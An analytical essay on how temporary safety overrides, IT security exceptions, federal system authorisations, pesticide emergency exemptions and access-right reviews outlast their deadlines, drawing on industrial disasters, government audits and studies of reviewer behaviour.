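The first took place at the Nypro works at Flixborough, in the north of England. The plant heated cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, in six large reactors in a row. In late March 1974, staff found a crack in the fifth. They took it out and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe, 20 inches across. The two reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe was bent. It had flexible bellows at each end and rested on scaffolding. The plant restarted on 1 April. On 1 June the pipe gave way, and the escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people.

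The Court of Inquiry found that the engineers had checked whether the pipe could carry the flow and whether a straight pipe of that size could take the pressure. They had not calculated the forces that the pressure would exert on a bent pipe between two bellows. Their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The works engineer had left some months before, and nobody on site had a professional qualification in mechanical engineering.

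The temporary pipe at Flixborough failed after two months, while the plant still needed it, so it is a poor example of a temporary change that stayed too long, though people often cite it as one. A 90-day limit would have made no difference. A 30-day limit would have brought the pipe up for renewal on 1 May. If the reviewers had relied on the log, they would have seen a month of steady running and signed. If the rule had required a calculation by a qualified engineer, the plant would probably have stopped, but the same requirement on 1 April would have kept it from starting. The pipe was not assessed when it was approved. An expiry date gives a second chance to assess a change, which helps only if the second assessment is better than the first.

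The second disaster was at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed into a vent stack and poured out of the top. The vapour caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigates such accidents, found that BP had started the unit even though staff had reported faults in the tower's level indicator, in the sight glass operators used to see the level, and in a pressure control valve. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

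In a reactor or an airliner, reported faults in comparable safety equipment would have had to be fixed within a time limit, or before operation could start. At Texas City they were outstanding repair jobs, and the plant could run with a faulty level indicator without anyone having to approve it or renew an approval.

The accident also involved temporary trailers, which BP had placed close to the unit as offices for contractors working on a different part of the refinery. All the dead were in or near these trailers. BP had put the largest one through its process for managing changes, but according to the board, contractors moved in before BP had finished the actions the review called for. An end date on the trailers would have helped only if it had fallen before 23 March. A rule that emptied them whenever a nearby unit started up would have been much more useful, because startup is one of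 the most dangerous operations at a refinery. It would have saved most of those people, however long the trailers had been there.

### How many overrides outlive their dates

Two disasters can't show how often overrides stay in place after the reason for them has ended, and good counts are scarce. *Inhibits and Overrides*, a thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, suggests a way to get them. It used control-system logs from a group of installations run by the Norwegian oil company Statoil, now Equinor, to find safety signals that operators had switched off. The analysis covered the trend over time, long-lasting cases, the busiest periods, and the signals switched off most often. It also looked for backup signals that were off at the same time as the signals they backed up. This last check is the most valuable, because forms seldom show such pairs, while the logs record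 them even if nobody reports them.

Plants still can't tell from the logs whether an override was overdue unless they record the approved end date in the same place. Marsh's *Managing the Defeat of Safety Instrumented System Trips and Alarms*, a position paper by the insurance broker's risk engineers, includes sections on performance indicators and audits for this purpose. Companies have little reason to publish figures on overdue overrides, although insurers have good reason to want them.

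Stricter deadlines would also add to an already heavy workload. Process Improvement Institute (2025), a consultancy, describes a client with about 1,000 staff and ten production plants, where each bypass or deferred inspection needs its own small risk assessment. The assessments overwhelmed the qualified staff and delayed the changes, and the client complained that the results were often too cautious and often too optimistic. The consultancy sells a statistical method for making the same decisions, so it has an interest in criticising the current one. If its account is fair, a site like this has no engineers to spare for the extra renewals that shorter terms would require.

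### Does a deadline work because something stops?

Side by side, the schemes look like this:

| | Reactors | Airliners | Process plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Fixed, often 72 hours; up to 30 days with a risk calculation | 3, 10 or 120 days, or set for the item | Set by the employer |
| If nobody acts | The reactor must shut down | The aircraft may not take off | Depends on the plant's own rules |
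| Extension | Licence change or temporary relief from the NRC | One by the airline for categories B and C, then the FAA | Usually the plant's own managers |

It is plausible that people keep to a time limit when the default is to stop operating once it expires. The comparison can't establish this, because reactors and airliners also differ from refineries in other ways. They have a regulator that knows each site or airline, a list of equipment agreed in advance, and staff who can lose a licence for ignoring the list. Any of these might explain why people take the time limits seriously.

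In August 2001 the NRC asked reactor owners to look for cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, and it wanted the plants most at risk to do so by the end of the year. The owner of Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, preferred to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the following spring. Unlike a completion time, the NRC's deadline did not itself require a shutdown, so the reactor could keep running past it unless the NRC ordered it to stop. The agency's staff drafted an order, then agreed to let the plant run until 16 February 2002. When workers inspected the lid, they found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through its thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

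The NRC's Inspector General later concluded that the NRC had made the decision largely to spare the owner expense. The NRC holds plants to a 72-hour limit on a diesel generator, but it gave way on a date that it would have had to act to enforce. This supports the idea that the default matters, since the industry, the staff and the money at stake were much the same. However, it is only one case, and it is famous because it nearly ended in an accident. The NRC also sometimes extends ordinary completion times, so a shutdown default makes a delay harder to get but not impossible.

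The main objection to such defaults is that people under a hard deadline hurry. A mechanic with six hours left and $1 million a day at stake may skip a test or refit a part that should have been scrapped. Suppose a generator can be repaired in three days under pressure or in seven with care. The slower repair leaves the plant without the generator for four more days. If the hurried repair leaves a hidden fault, the plant is without it until the next monthly test, or about 30 days. Hurrying is therefore worse if it raises the chance of a hidden fault by more than 4/30, or about 13 percentage points. The true threshold is somewhat lower, because operators can avoid working on the other generator when they know that one is out, but not when the fault is hidden. It would be surprising if hurrying caused a hidden fault in one extra repair in eight, so moderate pressure is probably worth it for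 short extensions. Where tests are yearly, the threshold falls to about 1 percentage point and the objection becomes serious.

The other way to meet a deadline is to change what counts as a defect. Nuclear operators have to judge whether a pump that is working poorly is still operable, and if they decide it is, the 72-hour limit never starts. The FAA has closed some of the equivalent gaps by barring airlines from moving an item into a more lenient category or calling a component of a listed item nonessential. But an airline can still clear a fault without fixing its cause, and when the fault comes back it counts as a new one. Indonesian investigators found this pattern in the records of the AirAsia airliner that crashed into the Java Sea in December 2014. The system that limits rudder movement had malfunctioned 23 times in the previous twelve months, and maintenance staff had mostly responded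 by resetting or testing a computer. On the last flight the fault returned, and the pilots lost control after trying to deal with it.

Process plants also clear recurring faults without fixing the cause, even when they have no deadline to avoid. At the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, the gauge on one tank stuck 14 times between the end of August and 11 December 2005. Staff freed it each time but only sometimes recorded it as a fault, and the maintenance contractor never found the cause. On 11 December the gauge stuck again while the tank was filling. The independent high-level switch also failed, and the tank overflowed, causing an explosion.

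In both cases, a count of overdue waivers would have shown no problem, because every fault had been dealt with promptly on paper. To judge whether a hard deadline is working, an auditor also has to check how many repairs finish in the last few hours of the term, how often the same equipment fails again within a month, and how many faults staff close after a reset without finding a cause. If those numbers rise when the term gets shorter, the deadline is closing waivers without removing the risk from the equipment.

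## Time limits on IT exceptions, system authorisations and regulatory exemptions

A reactor has to stop when its time limit runs out, but few office permissions have a similar consequence when they expire. A server keeps running when its security exception ends, and a farmer whose pesticide exemption expires in October still has the insects the next spring. Somebody has to enforce the date, and that person often has good reasons not to. Government auditors have followed a few such schemes for years, and in one agency they counted how many permissions continued past their expiry dates.

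### What software does when an exception ends

Large organisations set security rules for their computers, and the security team keeps a register of exceptions for computers that can't meet them. A good entry lists the person responsible, the machines and rules it covers, the compensating measure and the end date. Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, has a version of this built in. It checks customers' servers, databases and storage against policies the customers write, and Microsoft's *Exemption structure* describes the record that exempts an item from the check.

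Suppose a policy requires storage accounts to refuse connections from the public internet, but one account has to accept them because suppliers upload files to it. The customer creates an exemption that names the account and the policy, and puts it in one of two categories. "Mitigated" means the customer has met the policy's aim in another way, and "waiver" means the customer accepts the breach for now. The end date is optional, as are the fields in Microsoft's example for who asked, who approved, when they approved and a ticket number. There is no standard field for the compensating measure, so it would normally go in the description, which can't exceed 512 characters.

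On the end date, Azure stops honouring the exemption but keeps the record. The service checks the account again and reports that it breaks the policy, but doesn't change the account. If the policy only audits, as in Microsoft's storage example, the public can still reach the files after the deadline, and the only change is a line in a compliance report. A policy that blocks forbidden changes would also leave an account that is already running unchanged. In both cases, a person still has to read the report and close the account.

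Azure's scoring also gives teams a reason to renew exemptions. Exempt items count towards a customer's overall compliance, so the score falls when a team lets an exemption lapse without fixing the account.

Microsoft also publishes an automated check, described in *Policy waiver exemptions must expire*, that fails any waiver with no end date or with one more than 366 days away (customers can change this limit). The check looks only at the current end date, so a customer can extend a waiver every year and pass each time. A team could probably avoid the check altogether by filing the exemption as mitigated instead of as a waiver.

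Much of the advice on exception registers comes from companies that sell the software, and Microsoft's instructions include no figures on how many exemptions outlive their reasons. *The SFS Summer Research Study at UMBC* (2018) is slightly more informative. It describes how the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, handled exceptions to its firewall, which blocks unwanted connections from outside. Staff had made the exceptions by hand, which made it "difficult and error-prone" to end them on expiry. Around 2005 the IT department built a tool to automate the work, and exceptions became much easier to track. The study gives no count of overdue exceptions before or after. The tool also created a new risk, because a flaw in it might have let an attacker change the firewall for other machines, and nobody had ever tested its security.

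As early as 2001, *A Proposal for Dynamic Access Lists* described a firewall that regularly removes expired exceptions unless the user has sent a message asking for more time. The proposal also considers removing an exception once traffic through it stops, but rejects this as considerably more complex. That rule would have removed exceptions that people no longer use but renew out of habit.

*Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014), by the Office of the Inspector General at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), found gaps in how OPM recorded the security weaknesses it chose not to fix. OPM manages the federal government's workforce. When a scan finds a weakness that the agency has a business reason to leave alone, staff should record it as accepted. They had done this for desktop computers but not fully for servers and databases, three years after auditors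 first raised the problem. OPM also kept plans with target dates for fixing known weaknesses, and most of its systems had plans that were more than 120 days overdue.

### Federal systems that ran on after their authorisation expired

A US federal agency needs a signed authorisation to operate each of its information systems. Staff or contractors first test the system's security controls, such as its access rules and software updates, and report their findings. An official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In 2014 major systems needed a new authorisation every three years, and each renewal was supposed to include a new assessment.

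At the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), 21 systems were due for reauthorisation in the 2014 financial year. Eleven of them, 23% of the agency's 47 major systems, missed the deadline and kept running. Two of the 11 were support systems that hosted more than 65% of the systems OPM ran itself, two belonged to the office that carried out background checks for security clearances, and one belonged to the inspector general's office.

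The completed reviews were satisfactory. Esser (2015), the head of OPM's audits, told a congressional committee that his staff had criticised incomplete and poor-quality authorisations in 2010, seen them improve, and dropped the concern in 2012. By 2014 the problem was getting the reviews done at all. Some offices started too late, some hadn't budgeted for the contractors who help with testing, and some ignored the agency's templates.

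The auditors thought one core cause was that running a system without an authorisation had no consequences. They recommended judging system owners partly on whether their authorisations were valid. They also asked OPM's director to consider shutting down systems that had none, though this threat was never very believable for the system behind the government's background checks. The chief information officer's staff replied that they would keep authorisations current without interrupting the agency's work.

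In April 2015 OPM's chief information officer extended every system authorisation that had already expired or would expire through September 2016, according to a passage of the next audit reproduced on the blog beSpacific. OPM was about to rebuild its network and wanted to authorise its systems afterwards. But it soon scrapped the project and left the systems in the old environment without valid authorisations, according to FedScoop's *Audit: OPM still faces information security weaknesses 2 years after breaches*.

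The number of major systems with lapsed authorisations rose to as many as 23, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* (2015). In 2016 OPM ran what it called an authorisation sprint to clear the backlog, but 18 major systems still lacked a current authorisation that November, as Federal News Network and other outlets reported. The sprint's hurried reviews also gave the signing official less information than OPM's earlier reviews, which had been good but late. The inspector general found that the assessors had lacked the accurate and complete information they needed for valid decisions about risk, according to GovCon Wire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017).

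In the summer of 2015, between the first two of these audits, OPM disclosed that intruders had stolen records on more than 21 million people. The audits don't establish that the lapsed authorisations were to blame. The auditors acknowledged that a system without a valid authorisation isn't necessarily insecure, but they thought it much more likely to have undiscovered weaknesses. Some systems with valid authorisations were probably just as exposed. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general also found systems there running on expired authorisations, according to ExecutiveGov.

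### Replacing the three-year deadline with monitoring

A three-year assessment can be out of date within weeks, because every update changes the system. The White House budget office, which sets the rules for federal authorisations, now lets agencies authorise systems on an ongoing basis. Staff test different controls throughout the year, and software scans for known weaknesses. The authorising official monitors the results and reconsiders the authorisation when they get worse or the system changes significantly. Otherwise the authorisation continues by default, so event-based review in effect replaces the fixed term.

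The formula for extra life gives an idea of what the change could achieve. If a three-year assessment has an 80% chance of catching a fault, the fault lasts 2.25 years on average. A monthly scan with only a 30% chance of catching it each time would cut that to just under three months. Scans are much less useful for problems that software can't recognise, such as a system that the agency no longer needs or a risk that an official accepted years ago for reasons that no longer apply. Abolishing the three-year assessment removes the one occasion when somebody might have asked about these problems.

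Continuous authorisation therefore depends on monitoring that works. In 2014 the OPM auditors still insisted on three-year renewals because the agency did not adequately test the security controls of all its systems. An outside accounting firm examined 24 systems at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for the VA Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). VA has an independent group to assess security controls, but the group could reach only a small portion of the systems that came up for authorisation in a year. VA relied on self-assessments for the rest, and the firm had noted in the past that the people doing them were not independent of the systems they supported.

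VA rejected the recommendation to improve this, which the auditors had also made in earlier years. It argued that federal standards don't require an independent check of every control before an official signs, and that agencies may concentrate on the largest risks. The auditors agreed that a large department should do this, but said VA had given no evidence that its independent group was doing so. The disagreement is about who does the reviewing. People who monitor a system they run may notice faults sooner than an outsider would, but they have less reason to report that the system should not be running. The audit doesn't compare break-ins or undetected faults under periodic and continuous authorisation, so it can't show which leaves less risk.

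### Emergency exemptions for pesticides

American farmers can normally use a pesticide only on the crops for which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. If no registered product works against a new or newly resistant pest, a state can ask the EPA for an emergency exemption. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Measures and Management Controls Needed to Improve EPA's Pesticide Emergency Exemption Process* (2018), most exemptions last up to a year, those to keep out invasive pests can last three years, and those for cases too urgent for the usual application last 15 days.

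An exemption lapses on its end date, and the state has to apply again if the emergency continues. The regulations also require progress towards permanent registration of the use. After three years, or five for some minor uses, the EPA may refuse to repeat an exemption if the manufacturer has made no effort to register the use. This is a sensible design because it uses renewal to push for a permanent decision, although the EPA is free to keep renewing without that effort.

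Between January 2010 and early September 2017 the EPA received 1,104 applications for exemptions. The inspector general's report doesn't give the proportion that repeated an earlier exemption, but a researcher could work it out from the EPA's public database, which lists the chemical, crop, pest, applicant and dates for each one. The database didn't include the acres treated, so the public couldn't tell a 1,000-acre exemption from a million-acre one. The EPA also didn't report whether exempted uses later gained full registration. Its only official measure of the scheme was the average number of days it took to review an application.

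EPA staff cited falling numbers of applications as a sign of success, but the auditors objected that these numbers did not measure harm to people or wildlife. When the auditors recommended measuring the effects, the agency replied that doing so was neither appropriate nor feasible.

Most of the figures on renewal come from a campaign group, the Center for Biological Diversity. In its *Petition for Rulemaking to Limit Specific Emergency Exemptions for Pesticide Use* (2020), the group asked the EPA to limit the most common type of exemption to two years in any ten, and said that some uses had been approved for up to nine years in a row. It counted 17 states with exemptions for sulfoxaflor, an insecticide that is toxic to bees. Of these, 14 had received exemptions for at least four consecutive years and six for at least six. Bloomberg Law's *States Overuse 'Emergency' Pesticide Exemptions, Watchdogs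 Say* (Allington, 2020) describes requests from Maryland, Pennsylvania and Virginia to use another insecticide, dinotefuran, against stink bugs on fruit trees for what would have been the tenth year in a row if approved. The group picked these cases to support its argument, so they show that long runs of renewals happen but not how common they are.

Two features of the scheme limit how much the EPA re-examines an exemption at renewal. First, six months after an exemption expires, states must report how much pesticide farmers used and any harm they noticed. If a state immediately renews a year-long exemption, the new one will be half over before the EPA receives the report on the last. The delay matters less for an exemption that covers only a summer. Second, in 2006 the EPA began to let applicants for some repeat exemptions certify that the emergency continues. The EPA's notice, *Pesticides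 unregistered uses under emergency conditions; emergency exemption process; revisions*, describes the change as a way to simplify applications and speed up decisions without weakening protection. For a pest that returns every summer, this probably saves work that would achieve little. But the certification concerns the pest, and by the fourth year it may be more useful to ask what has happened to the pesticide's registration.

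### When the regulator misses the deadline

Letting a permit lapse is harsh if the regulator caused the delay. A town could lose the right to run its sewage works because an agency was slow to process its renewal. Under the Clean Water Act, permits to discharge waste water into American rivers last at most five years. If the holder applies for renewal in time and the agency doesn't decide before the permit expires, the old permit generally stays in force until the agency decides.

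The old pollution limits remain enforceable during the delay. If the agency takes four years to act on an application, the works will operate for nine years under conditions based on what engineers knew about the river at the start. A holder with generous limits also has no reason to hurry the agency. The five-year term therefore guarantees that the holder applies, but the timing of the review depends on the agency's workload.

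An Iowa rule takes the opposite approach. Under the Iowa Administrative Code's *Time period of waiver*, a state commission must make its waivers temporary unless the applicant shows that a temporary one would be impracticable. A temporary waiver carries "no automatic right to renewal", and the commission may renew it only if it finds that the grounds still exist. The wording suggests that the waiver ends if the commission does nothing, so any delay harms the holder. That is easier to justify for a waiver than for a permit that a business needs in order to exist. The text isn't evidence of how often the commission refuses renewal. An important difference from the pesticide test is that the holder doesn't have to show any progress towards complying with the waived rule.

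A permit that continues by default still comes back to the agency eventually, but Coglianese and colleagues describe an exemption with no expiry date. In 1973 the EPA excused ships from needing permits for certain discharges because, as an official later put it, "we thought that was not an important area to deal with". For decades, ships went on releasing ballast water, which they carry for stability, into the Great Lakes. The water brought in zebra mussels, which biologists found there in 1988 and which clog pipes and do millions of dollars of damage a year. If the exemption had needed renewal every five years, the EPA would have had to reconsider it with that evidence by 1993 at the latest. Instead, environmental groups had to sue, and a federal appeals court ruled against the exemption in 2008. A renewal decision in 1993 might not have gone differently, but the EPA would have had to give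 a reason for it.

### Why renewal becomes routine

People build their plans around a permission once they have it. When the storage account first received its exemption, the company could have found another way for suppliers to send files. Three years later, forty suppliers may have connected their own software to the account. Similarly, a fruit grower who has relied on an insecticide for nine summers has probably stopped looking for alternatives, and can't move the orchard. Refusing therefore becomes more disruptive with each renewal, even if the original reason for the permission has weakened. The insecticide's manufacturer may also have less reason to finish registering a product it can already sell.

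Reviewers face the consequences of a refusal more directly than those of a renewal. If an official refuses an exemption and the crop fails, the growers know by the autumn whom to blame. Harm to bees from a renewal would be spread over several states and several years, and might have other causes. The law also favours exemptions. Coglianese and colleagues found that American agencies have more freedom when they lift obligations than when they impose them, and that courts review decisions to lift them less closely. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), advises agencies to treat similar parties alike unless there are extenuating circumstances. This is fair, but when sixteen states already have an exemption, an official who wants to refuse the seventeenth has to explain what is different about it.

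Refusals also take longer than renewals, because the reviewer has to give reasons and deal with the reply. Suppose a renewal takes two hours, a refusal takes ten, and a reviewer has 200 hours for 100 requests. Each refusal takes as long as five renewals, so four other requests go late. A conscientious reviewer who wants to keep everyone's permission valid therefore has a good reason not to look for problems.

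Arrears can also build up when staff do their jobs well but there are too few of them. An agency with 47 systems on three-year terms has to complete nearly 16 re-authorisations a year. If it has enough staff for only 12, each system eventually waits 3.9 years for its next one and spends the last 0.9 years without a valid authorisation, so 23% of the systems are overdue at any time. OPM's figure for 2014 was also 23%, although its arrears had other causes too and came on suddenly. In general, the share of systems overdue settles at the share of the required work that the agency can't do. On two-year terms, the same staff would leave almost half of the systems overdue. Managers who can't hire more people may prefer to extend everything by memo, as OPM did, because that removes the arrears from the record.

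### When a high renewal rate is justified

A long run of renewals doesn't prove that nobody is checking, as critics of these schemes often assume, because many needs really do last. If permissions are needed for ten years on average, and needs end at a constant rate, a perfect reviewer will renew about 90% of them each time with one-year terms and about 97.5% with three-month terms. A higher renewal rate may therefore result only from a shorter term.

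Careful reviews could have produced the sulfoxaflor figures. If 14 of 17 states got exemptions at least four years in a row, the chance of renewal was about 94% a year, and an insect that has settled in a region may well come back that reliably. According to another release from the Center for Biological Diversity, the cotton pest had been a problem for at least a decade and had developed resistance to four classes of pesticide. The group argues that a problem this old isn't an emergency, but the resistance also suggests that growers had few alternatives left.

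The EPA also refuses some requests, and in 2014 it turned down an exemption for a chemical that might disrupt hormones and that farmers could have spread on up to 3 million acres. The inspector general's report cites this refusal as an example of a benefit that the public database didn't show. The report doesn't specify whether the request was for a renewal, so the refusal is better evidence of how the EPA examines exemptions in general than of whether the agency becomes more lenient with repeated requests.

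Reviews with the same renewal rate can have very different detection rates. Suppose a reviewer approves 95 of 100 renewals. If 95 holders still need their permission, the reviewer may have got every case right. If only 80 do, the reviewer has caught at most 5 of the 20 unneeded permissions, a detection rate of no more than 25%. To distinguish these cases, an organisation must check independently which permissions people need, for example by examining a random sample in depth or by including a few requests that should be refused.

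The scheme may still be failing even if every renewal is correct. The EPA may be right each spring that growers have no registered alternative, yet after nine springs a pesticide has been in use for most of a decade without the assessment that registration requires. Each renewal settles only whether that year is an emergency, so nobody has to decide whether the use should be permanent. The limit of two years in ten would force that decision, but it would put the pressure on growers, who would lose the pesticide in the third year. Only the manufacturer can apply to register it, and the manufacturer may not think a small crop is worth the expense.

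The existing progress test is better targeted than a fixed limit, and the EPA could make it stricter. It could require the manufacturer to apply for registration before the third renewal, and refuse the exemption if the manufacturer has not applied. The agency would still have to be willing to refuse while growers were waiting. It could also publish how many exemptions end in registration, how many end because the pest has gone and how many continue. Long runs of renewals that end in registration would suggest that the renewals gave the manufacturer time to finish the work, which is a reasonable use of a temporary permission.

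## How reviewers decide when access comes up for renewal

Access reviews in IT departments are easier to study than pesticide exemptions because software records every decision and researchers have checked some of those decisions against the facts. Much of the evidence comes from a group at the University of Regensburg in Germany, several of whose members also worked for Nexis, a company whose software runs access reviews. In a dissertation from that group, *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (identity and access management), Kern (2026) knew of no work by others on how to tell afterwards whether reviewers had decided correctly.

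### One right, from the list to the revocation

Suppose Anna used to record staff expenses and moved two years ago to a job approving them. Nobody removed her old access right, so she could now enter a false claim and approve it herself. Groll (2025) uses this kind of fraud in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* to explain why companies split such tasks between two people.

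When a review is due, the security team exports a list of who holds which right in each system and divides it among reviewers, who are usually line managers but sometimes the people who run an application. Okta's *Security access reviews* describes an access management product that e-mails each reviewer a link. Anna's manager, Tom, opens it and finds 84 rows. One shows Anna's name, a code such as EXP_REC_02, and buttons to approve or remove.

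Tom knows that Anna no longer records expenses. To decide correctly, he also has to know what the code allows and that the right is dangerous when combined with her new one. The administrator of the expenses system knows what the code allows, and the finance department knows about the dangerous combination. If Tom presses "approve", the software stores his name and the date for the auditors, and Anna keeps the right until the next review.

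If Tom presses "remove", the software or a technician has to take the right away. Okta lets reviewers end a person's access to a whole application, take away a single right within it, or remove the person from the group that supplies the access. Reviewers can restore the access until the review closes, either on its end date or when the reviewer closes it. After that, Anna would have to apply for the right again.

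A removal can also fail without anyone noticing. Companies often bundle rights into roles, so Anna may have the same right twice, once directly and once through a role called "Finance staff". Removing the direct grant would leave her access unchanged. Such duplicates are common enough to be worth cleaning up. Kern and his colleagues simulated two rounds of cleaning at a large financial company whose 7,344 users held 290,914 permissions, and the simulation removed about 22% of the redundant ones.

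### The five difficulties

In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people who work on access control and found five difficulties with reviews. According to Jaferian's doctoral thesis, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, the interviews were part of a field study of 19 security practitioners, and he also surveyed 49.

The most obvious difficulty is the number of permissions to review. The financial company's users held about 40 each, so a manager with 20 staff would have about 800 to check. At eight seconds each, that takes about an hour and three quarters without a break, and eight seconds is too short to ask anyone about a permission.

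Giving reviewers more time does less to fix a lack of knowledge, which Jaferian and colleagues called technical complexity. Rights often have uninformative names, and the knowledge needed to judge them is spread around the organisation. A line manager who knows the person may not know what a right's code means, and the application's administrator, who does, doesn't know what the person does all day. Reviewers who can't tell whether someone needs a right tend to let them keep it.

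The third difficulty is how often reviews happen. Reviewing access isn't a manager's main job, and a review may fail its audit if too few managers take part. According to Baumer and colleagues, regulations usually require only one review a year, but some organisations hold one every quarter in the hope that at least one will succeed. In a large organisation, one review may still be running when the next begins. Quarterly reviews seem to be common. Zluri, a software vendor with an interest in the subject, surveyed 215 people at American companies, and 47% said they reviewed access quarterly and another 27% monthly.

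Reviewers make mistakes even when they have the facts, because they press the wrong button or lose their place in a long list. Exceptional cases cause other mistakes. An employee covering for a colleague on leave, or attending a training course, may hold rights that look wrong for the job but are needed for another three weeks. A reviewer who doesn't know this may remove them too early, while one who does may approve them and not notice when the need has ended. Setting an end date when the right was granted would handle this better than any review, since the length of the leave or course was known then.

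### A company that revoked 1.2% of its rights

*Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) examines one quarterly access review at a European company with more than 15,000 staff, which Kern describes as a large telecommunications provider. The company asked 855 reviewers to judge 71,464 access rights held by 10,891 employees in 13 applications, about 84 per reviewer. The reviewers kept 67,116 rights (93.9%), revoked 887 (1.2%) and left the rest undecided.

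The 1.2% is only loosely comparable with the 22.8% of rights that Baumer and colleagues' ten experts thought excessive, though it looks far too low beside that figure. Nobody asked the experts about this company, and six of them were consultants, who probably see more companies that have trouble with access than companies that don't. The 1.2% comes from a single quarter, and earlier reviews may already have removed the easy cases.

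How well the company's reviewers did depends on what share of the rights were really unneeded. If it was 22.8%, they caught about one in twenty of the unneeded rights. If it was 5%, they caught about a quarter, and if it was 1.5%, they may have done their job well. Nobody investigated a random sample of the rights to estimate the true share.

Groll and colleagues looked for wrong approvals with another method, borrowed from crowd labelling, in which many people sort data such as photographs of galaxies and nobody knows the right answers in advance. They trained a model for each reviewer to predict, from facts about the employee and the access right, whether that reviewer would keep or revoke the right. To check an approval, they took a vote among the models of all the other reviewers.

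The first version approved almost everything. More than nine in ten decisions in its training data were approvals, and many models voted on departments and applications that their reviewers had never handled. The researchers then gave more weight to models whose reviewers had judged similar cases, and flagged an approval if less than 60% of the weighted vote supported it.

On 36,181 decisions about one large application, this method flagged 33 approvals. Experts from the company and from the IT security firm working with the researchers confirmed that 30 of them were wrong. The method therefore gave few false alarms, but the result doesn't show how many wrong approvals it missed. The researchers had set it to produce a short list that people could discuss in a workshop. The method also relies on disagreement, so if every reviewer approves the same outdated right, all the models will vote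 to keep it.

Some causes of wrong approvals raised in the workshops had little to do with judgement. Four wrong approvals were for two employees who had left the company in the previous month. Their manager knew this and revoked their other rights, but nobody had told the system administrator who approved these four. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

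### What students did when they had all the facts

The experiment by Baumer and colleagues removed most of these obstacles. The 102 students, most of whom studied business informatics or IT security, each played the head of a marketing department and reviewed the same 160 rights, half of which were unneeded. One student won a €100 gift card by lottery. A one-page document described the department's three teams and their work, and contained the information needed to decide every case. For example, it stated that graphic designers need a Photoshop licence and that the trainee had moved from the design team to the social media team. It also warned that an excessive right is a security threat and that a missing one might stop somebody from working.

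The researchers randomly assigned the students to three versions of the review screen. One had no answers preselected, one had "approve" preselected on every row, and one had "reject" preselected on every row. The students could change any answer in all three versions.

| Answer selected in advance | Average time | Rights kept | Unneeded rights among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 57.8% | 21.0% |
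| Approve | 19 minutes | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 51.8% | 22.9% |
| All students | 22 minutes | 56.1% | 21.6% |

All three groups did well. On average, the share of kept rights that were unneeded fell from 50% to 21.6%, and 99 of the 102 students improved the state of the department's access.

Selecting "reject" in advance made students remove more rights but did not improve their decisions. The difference in the number of removals between the groups was statistically significant. The average scores imply that students with "reject" selected removed about 64 of the 80 unneeded rights and about 13 of the 80 needed ones, compared with 60 and 8 in the group with no default. The share of unneeded rights in the last column is still higher for the "reject" group because it averages each student's own percentage, and results varied about twice as much in this group as in the others.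 One student in the group rejected every right on the list.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the study may have been too small to detect a difference. The researchers calculated that a study of this size had a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and only a 13% chance of detecting a small one. The defaults saved time, and students who had one found the task less frustrating.

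Students also kept too many rights when no option was preselected. They kept 57.8% when the right answer was 50%, although nobody would complain to them about a removal. Baumer and colleagues suggest status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, because the instructions described the rights as already granted. Their data don't test this. If it is correct, it would also explain why preselecting "approve" had so little effect, since students already tended to approve.

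### Why managers in the field remove so little

The students caught about three quarters of the unneeded rights, probably a far larger share than the telecommunications company's reviewers did. The main reason is the document. A student could look up why the trainee had Photoshop in a minute, whereas a real manager would have to find out that the trainee had moved, what the licence was for and whether anybody still wanted the trainee to help the design team.

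The mix of rights also made the task easier, because half of those in the experiment were unneeded, so a student who was unsure could remove one with an even chance of being right. If reviewers as accurate as these students faced 1,000 rights, of which 228 were unneeded, they would remove about 174 of those and 89 that people needed, so about a third of their removals would be mistakes. A manager who got complaints about that many mistakes would probably be much more cautious at the next review.

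Like the officials who decide on pesticide exemptions, Tom feels the consequences of a refusal more directly than those of a renewal. If he wrongly keeps a right and something goes wrong, he shares the blame with everyone who approved it before him. Suppose a wrong removal means an hour of phone calls and apologies for Tom, and a wrong approval is as bad for him as six minutes of them. He then benefits from removing a right only if he is more than 91% sure that it is unneeded. With little information he will almost never be that sure, so he will approve nearly everything, even if he is careful and honest. A wrong approval may be far worse for the company, whose data are at risk, than for Tom.

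A warning about carelessness won't stop this rubber-stamping. More training may help Tom recognise codes, but it does nothing about the phone calls. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies*, say that people who decide on changes to access rules are put on the spot and lean towards business or security interests depending on their position and circumstances. Moving the decision from line managers to the security team might therefore replace one bias with another, since the security team doesn't have to get the expenses out on time.

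Each student reviewed one department once, for about 20 minutes, while the telecommunications company's managers did reviews every quarter on top of their other work. Nobody in the experiment reviewed the same list twice, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from repetition.

### Showing reviewers what people use

If Tom's screen showed that Anna last recorded an expense 23 months ago, he wouldn't need to understand the code. The ten experts thought this kind of extra information would be among the best remedies for lack of knowledge, and Baumer and colleagues cite an earlier study that reported benefits from bringing outside data into reviews. Neither measures how many more unneeded rights a manager would remove.

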